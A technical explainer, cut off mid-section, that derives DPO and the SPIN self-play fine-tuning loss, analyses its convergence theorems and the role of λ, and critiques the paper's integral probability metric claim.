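# Self-play preference learning: SPIN, its adversarial interpretation, and how iterative and online DPO differ

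## Demonstrations, preference pairs and direct preference optimization

Self-play preference learning is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model using its own answers as the bad examples. A developer starts with a set of prompts and expert answers, has the model answer the same prompts, and trains it to rank the expert's answers above its own. The expert may be a person or a stronger model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning). SPIN's loss function closely resembles that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training on comparisons between answers. SPIN was also partly motivated by generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other.

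All of this is part of post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model saw in training, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as three key techniques in current post-training. DPO typically comes after supervised fine-tuning, and SPIN also starts from a model that has been through it.

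### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the beginning of a response, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ of $m$ tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before position $j$. A language model is a probability distribution over responses, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy. Generating text means sampling from this distribution, and a rollout is a response sampled from the model being trained or from an earlier copy of it. The probabilities are very small (a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$), so the formulas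 below use logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a demonstration dataset: prompts, each with an expert response. Write $p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$ for the distribution that produced those responses. SFT adjusts the weights to minimize

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

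where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, in this case over the dataset. In words, SFT makes the expert responses as probable as it can. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. It needs no rollouts.

Maximum likelihood also has a reading in terms of distance between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

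It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. Suppose a prompt has two good answers and experts give each of them half the time, while the model gives the first with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the expert side is

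$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61$$

and the divergence from the model side is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})=0.99\log\tfrac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\log\tfrac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64$$

If the model drops the second answer altogether, the data-first direction, or forward KL, grows without limit, while the model-first direction, or reverse KL, rises only to 0.69. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing something experts do, and reverse KL heavily penalizes it for producing something experts never would.

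SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence. Expanding the logarithm gives $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_{\text{data}}]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_\theta]$. The first term does not depend on $\theta$, and the second, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss. The divergence is smallest when $p_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$, where the model's answers have the same distribution as the experts' answers.

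SFT has no examples of bad answers. Probabilities sum to one, so making the expert response more likely must make other responses less likely. The loss does not specify which ones, so that depends on how the network generalizes.

### Preference pairs and the reward objective

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The rejected response gives the model an example of a worse answer, which a demonstration does not. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO.

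A person can label the pair, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that most popular datasets now use a strong language model to rate the outputs of other models. Some datasets use no such ratings. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the chosen responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. The source of a response determines its label, as it does in SPIN.

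To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how they come about. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It gives each response a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only the difference matters: adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. The model is a simplification. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call it an unreasonable assumption for comparisons pooled from many raters, as large datasets are, though they adopt it for most of their analysis.

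Before DPO, developers used these comparisons in two stages, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fitted a separate reward model to the pairs. Then they trained the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a frozen reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that SFT had produced:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

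The weight $\lambda$ (written $\beta$ in most DPO papers) controls how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference. Without this penalty, the policy can drift to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write the KL term as an average over the policy's own responses, flip the sign and divide by $\lambda$. The task is now to minimize

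$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, repairs that and defines

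$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

The quantity to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $p$. By Gibbs' inequality, the first term reaches its minimum of zero only at $p=p^*$, so the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with probabilities of 80% and 20% under the reference model, and the rarer one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The rarer response's probability rises from 20% to about 40% with $\lambda=1$, and to about 93% with $\lambda=0.25$.

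Fitting the policy to $p^*$ minimizes the reverse KL, with the model's distribution first, whereas SFT minimizes the forward KL. Swamy and colleagues describe RLHF as fitting a reward model to the data with the forward KL, then fitting the policy to that reward model with the reverse KL.

The formula is exact but hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach the optimum, sampling responses from the model throughout training. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also needs a "critic" network to estimate future reward, which adds computation and memory (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

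### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues avoided both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning by reading the closed-form solution backwards. If every reward function determines an optimal policy, then a policy also determines the reward function for which it would be optimal. Taking logarithms of the formula for $p^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

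The intractable $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the same $\lambda\log Z(x)$ appears in each:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\lambda\log\frac{p^*(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p^*(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The constant cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute in one pass over the text. The last step replaces the unknown optimal policy $p^*$ with the trainable one, $p_\theta$, and applies maximum likelihood to the labels of the comparisons, which gives the DPO loss:

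$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The score $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\lambda\log\big(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is called the log-ratio reward. It is positive if the trained model gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one. The two models are usually identical at the start of training, so every log-ratio reward is zero and the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair. DPO then trains the model as a classifier that distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one by their log-ratio rewards.

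Writing rewards this way loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals some log-ratio reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that this term affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, their DPO model beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters.

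The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ sets how hard. It is one half at the start, climbs to 0.98 for a pair in which the rejected response leads by a reward of 4, and falls to 0.02 once the chosen response leads by the same amount. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly thus stop mattering. A cruder version without this weighting can make the model degenerate, according to Rafailov and colleagues. (Their appendix prints the two rewards inside $\sigma$ in the wrong order. The main text has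 them right, and Lambert derives the same formula.)

DPO can make the chosen response less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement that is common in practice. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the chosen response loses 5 units of log-probability while the rejected one loses 20, the gap widens and the loss falls.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies one likely cause of the fall in chosen responses' probability. A single training step on a single pair behaved as the gradient suggests, with almost no effect on unrelated responses. In training on a larger dataset, updates for one response also affected others with similar meaning, which can lower the probability of chosen responses too. The fall tends not to reverse. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex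 $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three. This is undesirable for a method like SPIN, where the chosen responses are the expert responses the model is supposed to imitate.

Preference data are on-policy if the responses come from the current model, and off-policy if they come from an older copy, another model or a person. The original DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model, so the pairs are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the weights change. Pairs from a public dataset are usually off-policy from the start.

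### Generative adversarial networks

SPIN also draws on work in image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. Training adjusts $D$ to maximize $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$, where $x$ is now a real example, and $G$ to minimize it. For a fixed generator with distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. Given unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, at which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. In practice the two networks take turns training, and a generator that trains too long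 against an outdated discriminator can end up producing only a few distinct outputs. The target is the same as in SFT, a model distribution equal to $p_{\text{data}}$, but the generator approaches it through a learned comparison between real and generated samples. In SPIN, copies of one language model from successive rounds fill both roles.

### When supervised fine-tuning stops helping

In theory, once SFT reaches the minimum of its loss, the model matches the experts and can learn nothing more from their demonstrations. Chen and colleagues found that SFT falls short of this in practice. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues that other researchers had generated with OpenAI models. After the first pass over the data, a second and a third pass improved the average score on six benchmarks by no more than 1%.

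But the model's answers were still visibly worse than those in the dataset. Asked how commuters in Southampton mostly travel, the fine-tuned model gave exact and probably invented percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. The dataset's answer included a disclaimer about lacking current data and said buses had historically been the most popular choice. The model evidently had more to learn from the dataset, but raising the same log-probabilities in another round of SFT was not helping. RLHF or DPO could have been the next step, but both need preference labels, which a demonstration dataset does not contain. SPIN addresses how a model can learn more from a demonstration dataset once SFT on it has stopped helping.

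## How SPIN trains a model against its earlier self

SPIN trains a model in rounds, without a reward model or a judge. The model from each round generates the rejected responses for the next.

### One round of training

Call the model at the start of a round $p_t$, so that $p_0$ is the SFT model. A round has four steps:

1. Freeze $p_t$ and sample one rollout $y'$ for each prompt $x$ in the dataset.
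2. Pair each rollout with the expert response $y$ to the same prompt. The expert response is always the chosen one and the rollout always the rejected one, whatever they contain.
3. Make a copy of $p_t$ and train it on these pairs with a DPO-like loss, using the frozen $p_t$ as the reference model.
4. Put the trained copy, $p_{t+1}$, in the place of $p_t$, both as the source of rollouts and as the reference model.

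Chen and colleagues number the rounds from zero, so their "iteration 0" is the round that turns $p_0$ into $p_1$.

For the question about commuters in Southampton, the answer with the disclaimer becomes the chosen response and the one with the invented percentages becomes the rejected response. Another example follows a prompt through several rounds. Asked how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compared with that of its neighbors, the SFT model cited "given material" that the prompt did not contain. The expert response said it lacked current data and suggested looking up official statistics. After one round, the model opened with almost the same disclaimer and then described the local economy. After three rounds, it had learned to open like the expert response but not to stop there, and it went on to give growth forecasts to one decimal place, which it attributed to a 2019 report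 by the consultancy PwC.

### Deriving the loss from a two-player game

Chen and colleagues derived the loss from a game between a main player, which scores responses, and an opponent, which generates them.

The main player is a function $f(x,y)$ that should give high values to expert responses and low values to rollouts. The natural starting point is to pick the function with the largest average gap between the two:

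$$f_{t+1}=\arg\max_{f\in\mathcal F_t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_{\text{data}},\;y'\sim p_t}\big[f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal F_t$ is the set of functions allowed, which the derivation fixes later. The formula comes from integral probability metrics (IPMs), which measure how different two distributions are by the largest gap in average value that any function in a fixed class can show between them. If the functions in the class can grow without limit, so can the gap, and training would drive the scores of rollouts towards minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore put the gap through the logistic loss $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$:

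$$f_{t+1}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F_t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

This loss is never negative, and it flattens out as the gap grows, so widening an already large gap gains almost nothing. (Whether the objective is still an IPM after this change is a separate question.)

The opponent's task is to generate responses that the main player scores highly, without moving too far from the previous model:

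$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_t(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This is the RLHF objective again, with $f_{t+1}$ as the reward and $p_t$ as the reference model, so it has the same kind of solution:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f_{t+1}(x,y)/\lambda}$$

In general there is no guarantee that a language model of the given architecture can represent $\hat p$. Chen and colleagues avoided the difficulty through their choice of $\mathcal F_t$. They allowed only scoring functions that are log-ratio rewards of some model:

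$$\mathcal F_t=\left\{\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\;:\;\theta\in\Theta\right\}$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of possible weights. Finding the best scoring function now means finding the best weights. Call them $\theta_{t+1}$. Substituting $f_{t+1}=\lambda\log(p_{\theta_{t+1}}/p_t)$ into the opponent's solution gives

$$\hat p(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}=p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)$$

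The trained scorer, read as a language model, is already the opponent's best reply. A generative adversarial network has to train its generator separately, but SPIN only copies the weights. The two players collapse into a single loss:

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta,\theta_t)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_{\text{data}},\;y'\sim p_t}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

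As in DPO, the loss starts at $\log 2\approx0.69$. Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of an expert response by 5 and lowers the rollout's by 15. The margin inside $\ell$ is then $0.1\times20=2$, and the loss on that pair falls to 0.13.

### How it differs from DPO

Since $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, the SPIN loss is the DPO loss with the expert response as $y_w$, the rollout as $y_l$ and $p_t$ as $p_{\text{ref}}$. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIN in these terms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but claim three differences. First, SPIN needs only demonstrations, while DPO needs preference pairs. Second, DPO requires each chosen response to be better than the rejected one, while SPIN requires only that the distribution of expert responses be distinguishable from that of the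 model's responses. Third, SPIN repeats its training step, while DPO trains once.

The practical reason to use SPIN is the difference in data. Training in repeated rounds is a choice about how to run the method, not part of the loss, and other researchers run DPO in rounds too.

The claim about distributions is right in principle. If a response is as common among the experts' answers as among the model's, it appears equally often as chosen and as rejected, so at the start of a round the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel on average. But a real dataset has one expert response per prompt and SPIN adds one rollout, so any cancelling has to happen across different prompts. When a rollout is as good as the expert response or better, the loss on that pair still pushes the rollout's probability down. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly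 an Adversarial Imitator* that such pairs can make the implicit reward overfit and destabilize training. DPO in practice also doesn't always start from pairs that someone has compared; the Olmo 3 data are an example.

### Where training can stop

Chen and colleagues proved two theorems about the loss. Theorem 5.2 identifies the point at which a further round changes nothing. It assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly, and that $\ell$ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss qualifies, as do several other common losses. Under these assumptions:

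- If $p_t=p_{\text{data}}$, the current weights $\theta_t$ already minimize $L_{\text{SPIN}}$, for every $\lambda\ge0$.
- If $p_t\neq p_{\text{data}}$, there is a value of $\lambda$ for which $\theta_t$ does not minimize it.

The first part follows from symmetry. When the model matches the experts, swapping the expert response and the rollout gives an equally likely pair. So if a new model has margin $z$ on some pairs, it has margin $-z$ on equally many others. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, which is the loss when the weights don't change.

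For the second part, the proof compares the current model with one that equals $p_{\text{data}}$. Write the latter's loss as a function $g(\lambda)$. It starts at $g(0)=\ell(0)$, with slope

$$g'(0)=\ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_t)+\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})\big]<0$$

so for small enough $\lambda$ the expert distribution has a lower loss than the current model. The restriction to small $\lambda$ comes from testing only that one competitor. Suppose the architecture can also represent the distributions in between, proportional to $p_t^{1-s}p_{\text{data}}^{s}$ for $s$ between 0 and 1. Such a distribution has the same loss at $\lambda$ as $p_{\text{data}}$ has at $s\lambda$, so some $s$ beats the current model whatever $\lambda$ is.

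SPIN can therefore stop changing the model only when the model's distribution matches the expert distribution, but the theorem does not prove that training reaches that point.

### What one exact round does

Theorem 5.4 gives the outcome of a round that reaches the exact minimum. It assumes the logistic loss, and a model flexible enough to represent the result. Then

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

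To see why, take two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt. A pair with $y_1$ from the expert and $y_2$ from the model occurs with probability $a=p_{\text{data}}(y_1\mid x)\,p_t(y_2\mid x)$. The opposite pair occurs with probability $b=p_{\text{data}}(y_2\mid x)\,p_t(y_1\mid x)$. If the scoring function separates the responses by $z=f(x,y_1)-f(x,y_2)$, the two cases together contribute $a\,\ell(z)+b\,\ell(-z)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $z=\log(a/b)$. The only functions that satisfy this for every pair are

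$$f^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be anything that depends on the prompt alone. Setting $\lambda\log(p_{t+1}/p_t)$ equal to $f^*$ and solving for $p_{t+1}$ gives the theorem.

The best scoring function is thus the log-odds that a response came from the expert rather than the model. The optimal discriminator of a generative adversarial network contains the same ratio. The Bradley–Terry model is a doubtful simplification when people compare answers, but it is exact with this scoring function because $\sigma(z)=a/(a+b)$ is the true probability that $y_1$ is the expert's response.

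The exponent $1/\lambda$ decides how far a round goes. Take a prompt with three possible responses, which the model gives with probabilities $p_t=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ and the experts with $p_{\text{data}}=(0.2,\,0.3,\,0.5)$. The ratios $p_{\text{data}}/p_t$ are $1/3$, 1 and 5. With $\lambda=2$ the theorem takes their square roots, about 0.58, 1 and 2.24, and multiplies them by $p_t$ to get 0.35, 0.30 and 0.22. Dividing by the sum, 0.87, gives the new model. The same calculation for other values of $\lambda$ gives:

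| $\lambda$ | $p_{t+1}$ after one exact round | $1-1/\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.52, 0.33, 0.15) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.34, 0.26) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.02, 0.10, 0.87) | −1 |
| 0.1 | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | −9 |

With $\lambda=1$, the model matches the experts after a single round. With larger values it approaches the target in smaller steps, and with smaller values it overshoots. The second response's probability starts at the right value but still changes when $\lambda$ is not 1, because the three probabilities have to sum to one.

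The last column of the table governs what happens over many rounds. Taking logarithms in the theorem and subtracting $\log p_{\text{data}}$ from both sides gives

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}=\left(1-\frac1\lambda\right)\log\frac{p_t(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}-\log Z_t(x)$$

where $Z_t(x)$ is the sum that normalizes the probabilities. It shifts all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it has no effect on their relative errors. Each exact round multiplies those errors by $1-1/\lambda$. They die away only if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means that exact rounds converge from an arbitrary starting point only if $\lambda>0.5$.

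In the example, the model at first overproduces the first response relative to the third by a factor of 15. With $\lambda=2$, that factor falls to 3.9 after one round and 2.0 after two. With $\lambda=0.5$, the second round takes the model from (0.02, 0.10, 0.87) back to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the model then alternates between these two distributions forever. Theorem 5.2 still holds because neither distribution is a stopping point, but the model never reaches the data distribution.

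Li and colleagues proved a related guarantee that, for $\lambda\ge1$, each exact round shrinks the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_t)$, to at most $1-1/\lambda$ times its previous value. With $\lambda=2$, the divergence in the example falls from 0.59 to 0.15, which is more than the guaranteed halving. Their proof requires $u^{1/\lambda}$ to be concave, which fails for $\lambda$ below 1.

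### Why training works with a small λ

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for the first three rounds and raised it to 5 for the fourth. Only the fourth round satisfies either the condition $\lambda>0.5$ or the condition of Li and colleagues' guarantee. At 0.1, each exact round would multiply the errors by −9. In the three-response example, the first round would put almost all the probability on the third response, and the second round would move almost all of it to the first response. The trained models showed no such swings, and their average benchmark score rose in every round.

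The likely explanation is that no round came anywhere near the exact minimum. Imagine that training moves the model along the path

$$p^{(s)}(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{s}$$

with $s$ growing from 0 at the start of the round to $1/\lambda$ at the exact minimum. The path passes through $p_{\text{data}}$ at $s=1$. For $\lambda=0.1$ that is a tenth of the way along, and everything after it is overshoot. A round that stops at $s$ multiplies the errors by $1-s$ in place of $1-1/\lambda$, and repeated rounds converge for any fixed $s$ between 0 and 2. Gradient descent on a large network will not follow this path exactly, but the picture shows how a value of $\lambda$ that would diverge under exact minimization can be harmless when each round is short.

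A more basic reason early stopping is unavoidable is that the loss on an actual dataset has no minimum if the model is flexible enough. Theorem 5.4 concerns averages over the true distributions, but an actual dataset has one expert response and one rollout per prompt. A flexible enough model can separate every pair and then always lower the loss further by widening the gaps. The outcome therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on $\lambda$.

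The value of $\lambda$ still matters, mostly because it determines when a pair stops contributing to training. As with DPO, the weight on a pair falls from one half to 0.02 by the time its margin reaches 4. To reach that margin, the log-probability gap between the two responses must widen by 40 when $\lambda=0.1$ but only by 0.8 when $\lambda=5$, so the fourth round could make only small adjustments. That fits the reason Chen and colleagues gave for the change, that the model was by then close to convergence. They had argued from Theorem 5.4 that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable near the target.

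Chen and colleagues tried running the first round longer, but with additional passes over its data, performance levelled off below what a second round reached. Fresh rollouts evidently contributed something that more training on the old ones could not. The old rollouts reflect the mistakes of $p_0$, some of which the model no longer makes.

### The recipe as run

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts at random from the same dataset and used only the first exchange of each conversation. In each round, they generated all the model's responses before training, then made two passes over the pairs in batches of 64.

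| Round | Rollouts from | Pairs | $\lambda$ | Peak learning rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p_0$ | 50,000 | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 4.3 hours |
| 2 | $p_1$ and $p_0$ | 100,000 | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 8.6 hours |
| 3 | $p_2$ and $p_1$ | 100,000 | 0.1 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 8.6 hours |
| 4 | $p_3$ and $p_2$ | 100,000 | 5 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 8.6 hours |

These times are for a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Generating 50,000 rollouts took another 1.5 hours per round, so the four rounds took about 36 hours in total, most of it for training. The first round had roughly 1,560 weight updates, and each later round had about 3,120.

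Anyone repeating the experiment has to check the training settings, model version and data. In the instructions for their published code, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) list a default of three passes per round, but the paper uses two. They also warn that the starting model has since changed under the same name, so their published rollouts come from an older version. In April 2024 they replaced the incorrect rollout datasets they had first uploaded.

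The "Rollouts from" column shows a departure from the published algorithm. Algorithm 1 in the paper takes every rejected response from the current model, $p_t$. From the second round on, the actual runs added the previous round's pairs to the new ones, so half of the rejected responses came from $p_{t-1}$. The reference model in the loss was still $p_t$ alone. Alami and colleagues called this inconsistent, because the DPO loss is derived from a KL penalty towards the reference model, and the original DPO recipe samples its responses from that model.

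The mismatch also changes the theory. Repeating the argument for Theorem 5.4 with rollouts from the mixture $m_t=\tfrac12(p_t+p_{t-1})$ gives

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{m_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Training now stops only when both the current model and the previous one match the experts. In the three-response example with $\lambda=1$, the first exact round reaches (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The second round still includes rollouts from the original model, which gives the first response too often and the third too rarely. The update corrects for this again and overshoots to about (0.08, 0.24, 0.68). Further exact rounds would bring the model back towards the target, with smaller overshoots on the way.

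However, the older rollouts may make training more stable, which is the reason Chen and colleagues gave for using them. Alami and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a model of about 2 billion parameters, using a variant of SPIN whose reference model also includes a small share of the starting model. After three rounds, the average score over six benchmarks was 47.6 with rollouts from the two previous models and 46.7 with rollouts from only the latest. Part of that gap may be due to chance. The two settings are identical in the first round, when there is only one model to sample from, yet their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, already differed by 1.1 points. After the third round, the difference on GSM8K was 3.1 points, which accounts for more than half of the gap in the average.

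## The integral probability metric claim and where it holds

Chen and colleagues call SPIN's objective "motivated by" an integral probability metric (IPM) when they derive the method, which is fair. But when they compare it with DPO, they write that SPIN "relies on maximizing the IPM", which would mean that every round computes a distance between the model and the experts. That is wrong for the loss they trained with, and the linear loss that their derivation starts from does not give a useful distance either.

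### How the function class fixes the metric

Müller (1997), in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, gave a unified treatment of these metrics. For a class of functions $\mathcal F$ and two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the metric is

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_{P}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\big|$$

where "sup" is the largest value, or the limit if no function quite reaches it. If the class contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, the absolute value is unnecessary.

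Everything depends on which functions the class allows. Take a prompt with two possible responses, which experts give with probabilities $p_{\text{data}}=(0.8,\,0.2)$ and the model with $p_t=(0.5,\,0.5)$. A scoring function here is just a pair of numbers, and the gap in average score is

$$0.8f(y_1)+0.2f(y_2)-0.5f(y_1)-0.5f(y_2)=0.3\,\big(f(y_1)-f(y_2)\big)$$

The IPM is therefore 0.3 times the largest difference in score that the class permits:

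| Functions allowed | Metric | Largest $f(y_1)-f(y_2)$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values between −1 and 1 | Total variation | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1-Lipschitz, with the responses a distance $d$ apart | Wasserstein-1 | $d$ | $0.3\,d$ |
| Unit ball of a kernel, with similarity $s$ between the responses | Maximum mean discrepancy | $\sqrt{2-2s}$ | $0.3\sqrt{2-2s}$ |
| All functions | None of practical use | Unlimited | Infinite |

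Total variation adds up the absolute differences in probability (many textbooks halve it, which would give 0.3). It ignores what the responses contain, so a paraphrase of the expert's answer counts as no closer to that answer than gibberish.

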